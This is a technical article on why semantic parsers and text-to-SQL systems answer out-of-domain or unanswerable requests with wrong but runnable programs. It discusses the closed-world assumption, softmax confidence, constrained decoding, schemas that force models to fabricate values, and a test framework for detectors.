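# Detecting out-of-domain inputs to question-answering and semantic-parsing systems without out-of-domain training data

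## What a semantic parser does and which inputs fall outside it

Semantic parsing translates ordinary language into a program that a computer can run. It lets people question a database without learning its query language, and voice assistants use it to turn a spoken request into an action such as setting an alarm. The program may be in SQL, the standard language of relational databases, in SPARQL, which serves knowledge bases that store facts as a graph, or in a language a company designed for its own assistant. Each language covers a limited range of tasks, but users can type anything, and many know only roughly what that range is. *Query Carefully* (Saxer, Aigner and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of one commercial text-to-SQL product in which 20% of users' questions were problematic, for instance because they were ambiguous or asked for something the database did not hold.

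An out-of-domain input is a request entirely outside the system's task, such as "Switch on the lights!" sent to a system that answers factual questions. The parser usually generates a program for it anyway. If that program runs, the user gets a wrong answer with no warning.

### From a sentence to an answer

Suppose someone asks a question-answering system, "What is the capital of France?" The system relies on a knowledge base, which *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?* (Patidar, Faldu and colleagues, 2022) describes as having two layers. The upper layer is the ontology, or the schema if the knowledge base is a database. It lists the types of entity (country, city, person) and the relations that can hold between them (capital, population, place of birth). The lower layer contains the entities and the facts. Leaving numbers and dates aside, a fact is a triple of an entity, a relation and another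 entity, so the set of facts F is a subset of E × R × E, where E is the set of entities and R is the set of relations. For example, F contains (France, capital, Paris).

The parser reads the question and writes a program. In simplified SPARQL it looks like this:

`SELECT ?x WHERE { France capital ?x }`

To execute the program, the database engine finds every triple that begins with `France` and `capital` and returns the third element, Paris. The parser does not need to store that fact; it only has to choose `France` and `capital` from the available symbols and put them in the right order. Patidar and colleagues call a program valid if it executes without an error, but a valid program can still answer the wrong question. If `population` replaced `capital`, the program would still run, but it would return a number instead of a city.

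Parsers for assistants work in much the same way, with actions in place of lookups. *Low-Resource Domain Adaptation for Compositional Task-Oriented Semantic Parsing* (Chen, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2020) introduced TOPv2, a dataset of assistant requests. In TOPv2, "Driving directions to the Eagles game" becomes an operation for getting directions, whose destination is itself an operation that looks up an event. The dataset's eight domains, which range from alarms to weather, use a total of 80 such operations and 82 kinds of argument. For any input, the paper's parser can output only these 162 labels and words copied from the user's sentence.

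These systems now do well on suitable questions. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent text-to-SQL systems exceed 80% execution accuracy on BIRD, a standard benchmark, but notes that such benchmarks contain only well-formed questions that the database can answer. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 current models on questions with a planted flaw and found that they still tend to write runnable SQL unless the prompt warns them.

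### The closed-world assumption

Bacciu, Damonte and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Ontology Gaps in Semantic Parsing*, trace the problem to the closed-world assumption, a term from database theory. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, illustrated it with an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If no entry shows Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, one concludes that it does not connect them, so the database does not need to record that negative fact.

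Reiter illustrates the closed-world assumption with a smaller example, which has four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). The database records that a teaches A and B, that b teaches B and that c teaches C. Under ordinary logic, the query "Who does not teach B?" returns nobody, because no recorded fact rules out that c or d teaches B as well. Under the closed-world assumption, any positive fact that the database cannot prove counts as false, so the query returns c and d, as one would expect. To get that answer without the assumption, someone would have to enter eight negative facts, and in most real domains the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones.

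According to Reiter, the assumption requires total knowledge of the domain, with "no gaps in our knowledge". If we did not know whether a teaches C, we could conclude nothing from the absence of an entry. The opposite convention, the open-world assumption, allows for such gaps.

An airline can meet the condition because it schedules its own flights. But the condition covers only facts stated in predicates that the database already has. In Reiter's setting, the query is already written in the formal language, so the language can express it. A semantic parser must first translate the user's words into such a language, so a closed-world assumption here would mean that some program expresses whatever a user may mean. No designer can guarantee that, because users decide what to ask.

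Bacciu and colleagues trained a parser without the symbol for "cause of death" and then asked it whether Christopher Columbus died from Covid before 2020. It wrote a runnable program that used "date of death" instead. Columbus died in 1506, so a test of the date alone returns true.

(The phrase has a different sense in machine learning. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, use "closed-world assumption" for the premise that training and test data come from the same distribution, which is a claim about statistics and makes no mention of symbols.)

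### Four ways an output can go wrong

Bacciu and colleagues sort parser failures into four kinds. Their examples all concern a system meant to answer factual questions.

- Parser error: the ontology has every symbol the question needs, and the parser still writes the wrong program. For "What is the capital of France?" it might write "weather of" where "capital of" belongs.
- Ontology gap: the question is within the task, but the ontology lacks a symbol for it. "What is the crime rate of France?" is such a question if there is no crime-rate relation. The parser may write the program for France's population instead.
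- Out-of-domain input: the input is outside the task, as "Switch on the lights!" is.
- Program that does not run: the output breaks a rule of the formal language or otherwise fails on execution, so it yields no answer at all.

The last item describes the parser's output, while an ontology gap or an out-of-domain input is a property of what the user typed, so one sentence can fall under two headings. A program that does not run is also the least harmful of the four, because the system can detect the failure by trying to run it. Bacciu and colleagues tested a parser trained on KQA Pro, a set of questions over part of the public knowledge base Wikidata. They found that 93% of the programs ran when the ontology had all the necessary symbols, and 46% still ran when a necessary symbol was missing. Execution therefore catches a little over half of the ontology gaps, and the rest reach the user as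 answers. It also misses parser errors that run, which made up about 11% of the runnable programs for questions the ontology could express.

Whoever repairs the system needs to distinguish parser errors from ontology gaps, because more training may fix an error but cannot fix a gap. The two are hard to tell apart by eye, since Wikidata has more than 10,000 properties and no annotator can remember them all. Out-of-domain inputs are easier for a person to recognise, at least when they are as unrelated to the system's domain as a request about a light switch.

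### Near-domain inputs

Many out-of-domain inputs are closer to the parser's domain. *Identifying Domain Adjacent Instances for Semantic Parsers* (Ferguson, Christensen and colleagues, 2018) describes a parser for air travel that can buy a ticket, report a flight's status, switch a flight, cancel it or book with miles. A customer writes, "Change my seat to 23A". The sentence is about air travel and its words resemble those of the training data, but the ontology has no operation for seats. The parser may output the operation for switching flights, and the booking system would then move the customer to another flight, which is a more serious error than a wrong figure for France.

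Ferguson and colleagues call such inputs domain-adjacent; near-domain is a shorter name. The boundary can be very fine. "I want to fly to SFO with miles" has a program in their example, and "Upgrade my flight with my miles" has none, while "Transfer $200 to checking" is plainly somebody else's business. They define the property by the ontology alone, whatever the training data happened to contain. An odd phrasing of a supported request is thus not near-domain, even if the parser has never met anything like it. (For their experiment they produced near-domain questions by withholding one relation, or in one case two, from each of the eight domains of an existing dataset.)

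The near-domain label describes an input's topic, so a near-domain input can also have another label. "What is the crime rate of France?" is near-domain and also an ontology gap. "Change the population of France to 70 million" is both near-domain and out-of-domain, because editing its data is not a question-answering system's task.

### Ambiguous questions and missing facts

Sullutrone and colleagues' definitions help to separate ambiguous questions from unanswerable ones. Let f(q, D, K) be the set of programs that correctly answer question q on database D, given any background knowledge K, and count two programs as one if they return the same result on every possible state of the database. The question is ambiguous if the set has two or more members and unanswerable if it is empty. On a university database, "List recent courses" is ambiguous because "recent" could mean the last month or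 the last year. "List the administrative staff in the engineering department" is unanswerable if no table contains staff. The distinction matters because a system should ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question but explain why it can't answer an unanswerable one.

The size of the set depends on the database as much as on the sentence. "New York" may be a city or a state, but *ARCS* (2026), a study of ambiguity in text-to-SQL, points out that there is nothing to resolve if the database has only a city column. It also notes that a precise phrase can become ambiguous when several columns hold the same kind of information. For example, "Who is the coach of UCLA?" seems clear, but in an example from *Did You Ask a Good Question?* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2020), the table has one column for the season coach and another for the interim head coach.

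However, counting the programs that correctly represent an input does not distinguish an ontology gap from an out-of-domain input, because there are none in either case. For example, no SQL query on that university database can return the administrative staff (an ontology gap) or turn on a lamp (an out-of-domain request).

A question whose answer is merely missing from the data is a different case, because it has a valid program that returns nothing. Patidar and colleagues label such questions "No Answer" and use "No Knowledge" for questions with no valid program. They made examples of both by deleting parts of a knowledge base. If they delete the fact that C. Manning works at Stanford, a question that relied on it still has a valid program, but the program returns nothing. If they delete the relation "located in", questions that need it no longer have a valid program. *Iterative Repair with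 Weak Verifiers for Few-shot Transfer in KBQA with Unanswerability* (2024) distinguishes these cases further. A missing type or relation rules out a valid program, as does a missing entity named in the question, because the program has to mention that entity. If a fact is missing, or an entity elsewhere on the path to the answer, the program is still valid but returns nothing.

Saxer and colleagues give a test case from a cancer database: "List all genes overexpressed in Martian cancer tissues." The database has the columns this question needs, but not the value. They want the system to refuse the question, and they observe that a model can infer from the schema that a column is missing, but not that a value is. One can also argue that, under Reiter's assumption, the empty list is correct because the database has no matching row. On that view, a detector that refuses the question rejects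 a correct program. An empty list can mislead when the knowledge base is known to be incomplete, but the remedy is better data or a more carefully worded reply.

### A labelling procedure in two questions

Published labels for building or evaluating a detector are hard to reuse across datasets, because papers use the same terms for different things. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, call a query out-of-scope if it matches none of an assistant's supported intents, so near-domain requests and completely unrelated ones fall into the same class. In *SCARE* (2025), a benchmark for questions about hospital records, "out-of-scope" covers analysis that SQL cannot do, such as predictive modelling. Saxer and colleagues label "Which biomarkers are mentioned in the 2023 Nobel Prize research?" as "out of domain",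 although it is a factual question about biomarkers that the database cannot express, which makes it an ontology gap in the sense of Bacciu and colleagues.

Two questions produce a label without any of this vocabulary.

1. Is this the system's task? If it is not, the input is out-of-domain and the labeller stops.
2. Can the ontology express it? If no program could, the input is an ontology gap. If some program could, the input is in domain, and any wrong program for it is a parser error.

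Ambiguous questions and questions whose answers are missing from the data pass both tests, so neither kind is wrongly classed as out-of-domain.

To answer the task question, labellers need a written description of the task before they start. "Answers factual questions about people, places and works from an encyclopaedic knowledge base" would do for the running example. An input is probably within the task if stored information would satisfy the user, but it is outside the task if something has to change in the user's house or calendar. To answer the ontology question, the labeller tries to write the program by hand while consulting the list of symbols. This is slow on a large ontology, which is one reason researchers prefer to create gaps by deleting symbols they know about.

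Here is how the procedure labels some awkward inputs to the factual question answerer:

| Input | Grammatical form | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me the capital of France" | command | in domain |
| "Can you turn on the lights?" | question | out-of-domain |
| "France population" | noun phrase | in domain |
| "Paris is the capital of France." | statement | out-of-domain |
| "I'd like to know the capital of France." | statement | in domain |
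| "Did you grab coffee before rounds today?" | question | out-of-domain |
| "What is the capital of France, and turn on the lights" | question and command | one request of each kind |

Commands are an ordinary way to query a database. Reiter's sample query in 1977 was "Give all flights and their carriers which fly from Boston to England", and most of the university questions in Sullutrone and colleagues begin with "List". Lang and colleagues would describe the change from "What is the capital of France?" to "Tell me the capital of France" as a non-semantic shift, meaning a change of style that keeps the meaning the same. A detector that has learned to treat imperatives as out-of-domain will falsely refuse the command. Conversely, "Can you turn on the lights?" is a request for action phrased as a question, so answering "yes" would not fulfil it.

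Keyword queries such as "France population" have no verb, so the labeller has to supply the obvious request. The lack of a verb is not enough to determine which system an input belongs to, since "Driving directions to the Eagles game" is also a noun phrase but belongs to a navigation system.

Plain statements best show why a labeller should ask about the task first. The ontology has symbols for Paris, France and the relation between them, so a labeller who started with the ontology question would accept "Paris is the capital of France." even though it requests nothing. Zhang and colleagues likewise include declarative statements among the inputs that no SQL can answer. If a product team decided that its system should check such claims, the task description would change, and so would the label. "I'd like to know the capital of France" is a request, even though it is grammatically a statement.

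Small talk is often phrased as a factual question. The coffee question comes from *SCARE*, where it is an example of a remark to a hospital-records system that has nothing to do with the records, even though "rounds" is a hospital word. Three annotators checked whether the benchmark's small-talk, out-of-scope and missing-column questions fitted their assigned categories. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, between 0.86 and 0.91 for each pair of annotators. This is encouraging, but confirming a proposed label is easier than choosing one, and the benchmark kept only the questions on which all three agreed, while real traffic also includes questions on which they would disagree.

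When a sentence joins several clauses, the labeller should count requests rather than clauses. "I have to go to work early tomorrow, set my alarm" has two clauses but one request, since the first clause gives the reason for the second. The last row of the table has two requests, and each gets its own label. If the test format allows only one label per sentence, refusal is the defensible choice because no program carries out the whole sentence, but the labeller should flag such sentences so that they can be left out of the main score.

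The procedure also exposes a weakness in a published test. Bacciu and colleagues drew their 35,420 out-of-domain sentences from TOPv2 and gave "Turn on the lights!" as a typical example. But the TOPv2 examples that Chen and colleagues print include requests for information, such as "how cold is it?" and "I need to know if there's a lot of traffic". These are ontology gaps if the task is factual question answering in general, but out-of-domain if the task is answering from an encyclopaedia of lasting facts. The system should refuse them in either case, so the score for accepting and refusing is still valid, though it is less certain whether a system that scores well is detecting commands, unfamiliar topics or missing symbols.

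### The 2014 study of uncovered assistant requests

An early result seems to contradict the table. In *Detecting Out-Of-Domain Utterances Addressed to a Virtual Personal Assistant* (2014), Tur, Deoras and Hakkani-Tür concluded that how a person phrases a request matters more than what the request is about. They worked on Microsoft's voice assistant, Cortana, which passed anything it did not cover to a web search engine. Some of these inputs were ordinary searches, such as "obama politics". The rest, which they called orphans, were requests with a specific purpose that the assistant could have served but did not, such as "tivo the yankees game tonight" said to an assistant that covered only movies, music and games.

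To find orphans, they trained a classifier to separate assistant requests from web queries, using about 120,000 requests from the covered domains and 100,000 web queries. They left out one of seven domains at a time, as if Cortana did not cover it, and measured how many of that domain's roughly 20,000 sentences the classifier still recognised as assistant requests. It recognised 81% using word sequences alone, 86% using the shape of the sentence's syntax tree with the words removed, and 90% using the shape of its semantic analysis. With all features together, it recognised 100%.

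Tur and colleagues also checked which web queries the classifier picked out, by reading the 100 that each version rated most confidently as assistant requests. The version that used words had learned the old topics, so it found 50 requests in domains the assistant already covered and none in new domains. The syntactic version found 11 in new domains, the semantic version 12, and the version with all features 18. These counts are better evidence for the claim about phrasing than the recall figures, which show only a modest lead over plain words. The 100% recall is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate for the full set of web queries, and Tur and colleagues did not label enough of those queries to compute one.

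The finding holds for the contrast they studied because people talk to an assistant in sentences and to a search engine in keywords. Of the assistant requests, 31% began with a base-form verb, against 3% of the web queries, and the requests averaged 7.2 words against 4.5. A factual question answerer has to tell questions from commands instead, and form is a less useful clue there because both come as full sentences. The 2014 data already show this difficulty. Of the 100 web queries that the syntactic version rated highest, 48 were factual questions, among them "can you paint wood frame homes in winter", which opens with the same grammar as the command "can you change the alarm".

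## Why the system returns a wrong program instead of refusing

A parser can refuse only if its output language includes a way to refuse, and most parsers' output languages don't. Every sentence in the standard training sets has a valid program, as Bacciu and colleagues observe, so the parser is never trained on a sentence whose correct output is "no program".

### A choice among known symbols

A neural parser writes its program one token at a time, a token being a symbol or part of one. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), a theoretical paper on constrained text generation, gives the standard formula. If ℓ(v) is the score of token v, its probability is

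`p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(w))`

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The probabilities add up to one whatever the input was. Training raises the probability of the token that comes next in the annotated program, and there always is such a token.

Suppose a system that answers factual questions has only four relations, and a user types "Switch on the lights in Paris". The parser has found an entity, Paris, and still needs a relation. The scores below are invented, but the probabilities are calculated from them.

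| Relation | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| located in | −4 | 0.81 |
| population | −6 | 0.11 |
| capital | −7 | 0.04 |
| place of birth | −7 | 0.04 |

All four scores are low, which might have served as a warning. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to each of them would leave the last column unchanged. The parser picks "located in" with what looks like good confidence and writes:

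`SELECT ?x WHERE { Paris locatedIn ?x }`

The database returns France.

The right output would have been an empty program. A parser can in principle produce one by emitting its end-of-output marker first. But in every training example that marker came after a complete program, so the parser has learned to give it almost no probability at the start.

### Runnable programs for questions with a missing relation

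A parser forced to choose among known symbols does not always produce a runnable program, since it can combine them in ways that make no sense. Judging from their published scores, Bacciu and colleagues' parser wrote runnable programs for only about 7% of commands. Ontology gaps were much more dangerous. On 1,467 test questions built around 42 symbols that the parser had never seen, 46.3% of its programs ran, giving roughly 680 wrong answers.

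The rate depends on which symbols are missing. On two other sets of questions, each with its own missing symbols, it was 43.0% and 30.0%, while the rate for questions that the ontology could express hardly changed. A single figure for how often gaps go undetected therefore applies only to one parser and one list of missing symbols.

Bacciu and colleagues attribute the result to the parser's tendency to reproduce runnable patterns from its training data with the symbols it has. For the Columbus question, the parser had learned how to build a program around a person's death and a year, and it completed the pattern with "date of death". In another of their examples, the missing relation was "killed by". The parser left it out and completed the program with other relations, including "place of birth", so the program kept little of the original question. Gaps lead to runnable programs much more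 often than commands do, probably because a question near the training data supplies most of a familiar pattern.

### Grammar constraints remove the visible failures

A program that fails to run is at least a warning. Many current systems remove part of this warning by using grammar-constrained decoding, which prevents malformed programs. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a decoder that, at each step, masks every token that would make it impossible to complete a valid program and rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens to sum to one. In practice, the decoder masks a token by adding minus infinity to its score, which makes its probability zero.

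If a general-purpose language model does the parsing in the Paris example, it might, without a constraint, give "Sorry" a probability of 0.90 and split the other 0.10 among the four relations in the same proportions as before, so that "located in" gets 0.081. The grammar forbids "Sorry", so the decoder masks it and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.10, which brings "located in" back to 0.81. This is the same number as in the table, so someone who sees only the final probability cannot tell that the unconstrained model would most likely have answered "Sorry".

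The mask also does not look ahead, so it can push the output toward programs to which the model gives very low probability. Consider a grammar with two legal programs, A and B. The model gives 0.6 to the first token of A but only 0.01 to its second, and 0.4 to the first token of B and 0.99 to its second. Without the mask, it writes A with probability 0.006 and B with probability 0.396, so A makes up 1.5% of its legal outputs. With the mask, it writes A 60% of the time, because A's second token is the only legal continuation of its first and the decoder raises that token's probability from 0.01 to 1. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves that masked decoding can depart from the model's own distribution over legal outputs in this way. Out-of-domain requests are prone to this problem, because the model's most likely continuation of a legal beginning may well be one the grammar excludes.

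There are still good reasons to use grammar constraints. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks such as reading a receipt or calling a function. Without constraints, four of the five produced output in the required format only 78.6% to 92.9% of the time, and with constraints all five reached 100%. The content often improved too. Content accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.99 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and on the receipt task two other models stopped writing prices as text once the mask allowed only numbers.

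But one of Chavan's tasks required two function calls, a web search and an email, and the smallest model wrote only the search under every decoding method. The format allowed a single call, so the output was valid. Another model produced both calls under constraint, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that masking guarantees that a finished program belongs to the language but nothing about what the program means. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), each of 21 models produced valid JSON, a common text format for structured data, more than 84% of the time, yet none filled in more than 80.4% of the values correctly. Enforcing the format hardly changed the share of correct values in the three models tested for this.

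### How averaging hides a doubtful token

If the program runs, the parser's own confidence is the obvious next thing to check. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of the whole program, but this product shrinks as programs get longer. An 80-token program with every token at 0.99 has a probability of about 0.45, although no single step was in doubt. Bacciu and colleagues therefore use a standard correction and take the n-th root, where n is the number of tokens:

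`confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)`

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It makes long and short programs comparable, but it also spreads doubt about any one token over the whole program. Suppose a program has ten tokens. Nine are brackets, keywords and variable names that the grammar largely determines, and each has a probability of 0.99. The tenth token picks the relation and has a probability of 0.5. The product is 0.457, and its tenth root is 0.92. If the parser were guessing evenly among four relations, the tenth token would have a probability of 0.25, and the score would still be 0.86. If the program had twenty tokens instead of ten, with the relation at 0.5 and the rest at 0.99, the score would be 0.96.

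A strict threshold helps to some extent. Bacciu and colleagues' tuned cut-off was 0.985, which would reject all of these examples. But it would accept a 50-token program with the relation at 0.5 and the other 49 tokens at 0.999, which scores just above 0.985. It would also reject a correct program whose tokens were all at 0.98.

One alternative is to score a program by its least probable token, which gives 0.5 in the example however long the program is. *Zero and Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme, 2023) used this score to compare the two readings of sentences such as "The boy saw the man with the telescope". Averaging gave similar results, so dilution made little difference there. But that comparison was between two given programs for the same sentence, whereas a detector has to apply a fixed threshold to programs for different sentences.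 The lowest token probability can also be low for a harmless reason, such as when two conditions could be written in either order.

Better averaging can reveal uncertainty only if it is present in the parser's scores. Bacciu and colleagues plotted the confidence of correct programs, parser errors, ontology gaps and out-of-domain inputs, and found that the distributions overlapped. Some wrong programs scored as high as correct ones, so no threshold could remove all the wrong programs without also rejecting correct ones.

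### High confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a large class of classifiers becomes more certain as the input moves away from the training data. ReLU is a function, used inside many networks, that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

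In the proof, an input moves away from the origin in a straight line. Since there are finitely many regions and their sides are flat, the line eventually enters one region and never leaves it. Within that region, each class score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between two scores grows without limit unless their rates are exactly equal. If two scores grow by 2.0 and 1.9 per unit of distance, the gap at distance 1 is 0.1, and softmax gives the leading class a probability of 52%. At distance 10 it gives 73%, and at distance 50 more than 99%. This confidence comes only from the distance, since the network has learned nothing about this part of the space.

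Hein and colleagues conclude that methods that use only the classifier's output cannot identify such inputs. Temperature scaling, for example, divides all scores by a constant before applying softmax, so the classifier still approaches certainty, but farther from the training data. They contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on how close the input is to stored training examples. When the input is far from all of them, every score approaches zero and the probabilities become nearly equal.

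The theorem covers parsers only by analogy. It applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly apply even to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. Sentences consist of words from a finite vocabulary, and modern parsers use attention layers, which are not linear within regions. So the theorem does not imply that "Switch on the lights in Paris" will get a confidence near one. It does show that softmax confidence measures only how far one option leads the others, not how close the input is to the training data. For parsers, the evidence is the overlap that Bacciu and colleagues observed.

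A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), gives a remedy for the networks in the theorem. It adds an extra class whose score is constructed to exceed the scores of all the original classes far from the training data. The network then provably cannot become arbitrarily confident in any original class in that region. This guarantee comes from how the extra class is built, so it does not require training on examples of unfamiliar inputs.

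### A reject symbol that caught nothing

Bacciu and colleagues tried the learned version of this idea. They added a reject symbol to the parser's vocabulary and trained the parser to output it for questions whose programs needed a missing symbol. In their preliminary experiments, the parser correctly rejected none of the test questions, whose programs needed different missing symbols from those in training.

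The published score fits this account. Macro-F1 is the plain average of two F1 scores, one for accepting and one for refusing. Each F1 score combines precision (the share of the system's decisions that were right) with recall (the share of relevant cases it found). In the ontology-gap test, about 96% of the runnable programs belonged to questions the system should have accepted. A system that accepts everything would therefore have a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1 for accepting, which gives an F1 of 0.98, and its F1 for refusing would be zero. The average is 0.49, which matches the 0.490 scored by the parser with the reject symbol.

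Bacciu and colleagues attribute the failure to memorisation. The symbols behind the rejected training questions included "place of marriage", "doctoral advisor" and "killed by", while those in the test included "military rank" and "number of speakers". A parser can fit the training data perfectly by learning to output the reject symbol for questions about weddings and doctoral advisors. That rule doesn't help with a question about a sergeant's rank, which resembles many training questions that did have programs. Whether a relation is missing depends on the ontology as well as the sentence, and the rejected questions share no wording that distinguishes them from the others. The parser therefore learned to treat the reject symbol as another output in the softmax, associated with a few topics.

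This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. Bacciu and colleagues tested one parser on one dataset, and did not report whether more rejected topics or a different balance of examples would have helped. Examples of missing symbols can still be useful for training. A separate classifier trained on them, with the parser's internal signals as input, caught gaps that were absent from its training data.

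### PRECISE, an interface that refused

Older database interfaces could refuse a question because they had to account for every word in it. The clearest example is PRECISE, which Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz (2003) built and analysed in *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*. PRECISE builds a lexicon from the names and values in the database and synonyms from a general dictionary. Apart from function words such as "the", every word of the question must belong to exactly one lexicon entry, and each of those entries must match a different element of the database. The matches must also be compatible, so if the question names a column and a value, the column must be able to hold that value. If no such mapping exists, PRECISE rejects the question and asks the user to rephrase it.

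One example for PRECISE is the question "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?", put to a database of job advertisements. "HP" could be a company or a computing platform, while "Unix" can only be a platform. If PRECISE took HP as the platform, Unix would have nothing left to match. It therefore reads HP as the company, the only reading in which every word has a match. If two different readings remain, it asks the user to choose.

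"Switch on the lights in Paris" would fail at the first step on an encyclopaedic database that has no entry for "switch" or "lights". So would the question about Columbus and Covid if the database had nothing that matched "Covid". A neural parser doesn't have to match these words to database entries. It can produce a program that leaves out half the sentence, and the decoding procedure doesn't record what was left out.

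Popescu and colleagues tested PRECISE on several hundred questions Ray Mooney's group had collected from students for three databases. PRECISE answered 97% of the questions about restaurants, 88% of those about jobs and 77.5% of those about geography, and made no errors. They compared it with Microsoft's English Query and a learning system from Mooney's group. Both ignored the parts of a question they could not parse, and sometimes gave wrong answers as a result. On 70 new questions per domain, the learning system's precision fell by 5.6% on average, while PRECISE again made no errors.

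In exchange for this reliability, PRECISE refused more than a fifth of the geography questions. It declined "What are some of the neighborhoods of Chicago?" because it did not know the word "neighborhood". It correctly declined a question about the population density of major cities, because the database held that figure only for states. It declined others because they needed database functions that it did not yet support. A system that rejects unknown words cannot tell whether such a word refers to a relation the database lacks or is another name for one it has, so its false refusals depend on how complete its list of synonyms is. That was manageable for three small databases, but for Wikidata the list would have to cover the many ways people refer to each of its thousands of properties.

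### Language models with a fixed output schema

Language models now do much of the work that once needed a specially trained parser, and they can write "I can't answer that" in ordinary text. Applications often remove this option by requiring output that fits a schema, which is a list of named fields with a permitted type or set of values for each. The schema then has the same role as the parser's ontology. *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI's guide to its schema feature, warns that the model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema, because it always tries to fit the schema.

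OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty values or a set sentence in such cases. The schema has to allow these outputs, and by default it does not, because every field is required. A developer can let a field take the value null. The top level of a schema cannot offer a choice between two kinds of object, so a developer who wants either a program or a refusal has to put that choice inside a field. The response has a separate refusal field, but it is for requests that the model declines on safety grounds, so it does not cover harmless out-of-domain requests such as asking an encyclopaedia to switch on the lights.

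*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured the effect of the output format alone. It gave 13 models a social-media post with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, and asked how people had reacted. In free text, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials. When the format required a sentiment, a list of themes and a sample reaction, it invented them in all 40 trials. When every field also allowed a value meaning "insufficient evidence", it invented nothing. The input and the question were the same each time, so the model could evidently recognise that evidence was missing but needed an output option for reporting it.

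A second test by Usman most closely resembles semantic parsing. He gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. The model made up the customer's sentiment in 20 of 20 trials, because that field accepted only a few fixed values. It never made up a quotation, because that field accepted any text, so the model wrote that no quote was available. A relation in a program is like the sentiment field, because the parser has to choose it from a fixed list and cannot note any doubt about the choice.

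Adding an option to decline did not help every model. All nine open-weight models in the study still invented reactions in 60% to 100% of trials when the "insufficient evidence" value was available. Usman then enforced the schema during decoding for five of them, with 40 trials each, and none used the value for sentiment, themes or the sample reaction. Twelve times a model used it for how controversial the post was, after inventing the rest. This resembles the failure of the reject symbol, although the cause may differ, since these models were shown the option and sometimes used it. Some Claude models instead broke the format to refuse. Haiku 4.5 did so in all 40 trials of the social-media test, answering in prose that the fields could not be filled honestly. An application would probably have logged those answers as malformed output. The inputs in all these tests were artificial, and the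 models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the percentages are less informative than the differences between formats.

The same pressure occurs in a milder form when models extract lists from real documents. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, asked eight open-weight models to list items, such as the requests in an email, using a schema that demanded more items than the document contained. When the decoder enforced the minimum, 90.1% of the lists contained too many entries. Allowing "N/A" as an entry reduced this to 51.0%. Most of the surplus entries were real text from the document, such as the sign-off "Thanks, Alan" listed as a request, and about half would have passed a check that each entry occurs in the source. A wrong program made of genuine symbols is similarly hard to spot, because checking that each symbol exists would not reveal the error.

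*ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from long documents, notes that a model having difficulty can skip a field or leave it empty if the schema is not enforced, while constrained decoding makes it complete the whole structure. Many applications also remove this option by sending invalid output back to the model with the error message and asking again. When Barali and Paudel tried this with Qwen3.5-9B, the share of padded lists rose from 10.0% to 69.0%. They tested only lists, but a text-to-SQL system that keeps asking for a new query until one runs could likewise lose the errors that would have signalled a problem.

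## Building a test in which the detector has never seen the out-of-domain class

Nobody can collect examples of every request a system does not support. A detector trained to reject alarm commands may reject other alarm commands but still accept a request to translate a poem, so testing it only on alarm commands would overstate how well the detector works. Lang and colleagues warn that a small sample of out-of-domain inputs can bias a detector in this way. A better test keeps the whole out-of-domain class out of training. This takes care, because information about the class can also reach the detector through the parser's training data, the choice of threshold or the choice of which trained version to keep.

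### The Hallucination Simulation Framework

Bacciu and colleagues designed a procedure for such tests, the Hallucination Simulation Framework. (They call a wrong program a hallucination.) It starts from a dataset that pairs each question with a correct program, because the program shows which symbols the question needs. The steps are:

1. Divide the symbols of the ontology into a known set and an unknown set that do not overlap.
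2. Train the parser only on questions whose programs use known symbols alone.
3. Divide the unknown symbols into three groups, for the detector's training, development and test sets. Discard any question that needs symbols from more than one group.
4. Add answerable questions to each set, taking none from the parser's training data.
5. Run the parser on every question and record its program and internal signals. Label correct programs "accept" and all others "refuse".
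6. Train the detector on its training set and choose its settings on its development set.
7. Test the detector on questions that need the third group of symbols, and then on out-of-domain sentences from another dataset.

Bacciu and colleagues applied the procedure to KQA Pro. Its official test questions are not public, so they pooled the published questions and split them roughly 60/20/20.

| Split | Parser's questions | Detector's answerable questions | Detector's ontology gaps | Unknown symbols |
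|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 59,120 | 19,154 | 3,893 | 58 |
| Development | 19,700 | 546 | 546 | 10 |
| Test | 19,679 | 19,679 | 1,467 | 42 |

The answerable questions in the detector's training and development sets are the parser's 19,700 development questions, split between the two sets. The separate out-of-domain test combines 35,420 sentences from TOPv2 with the 17,524 KQA Pro test questions that remain after the parser's errors are removed.

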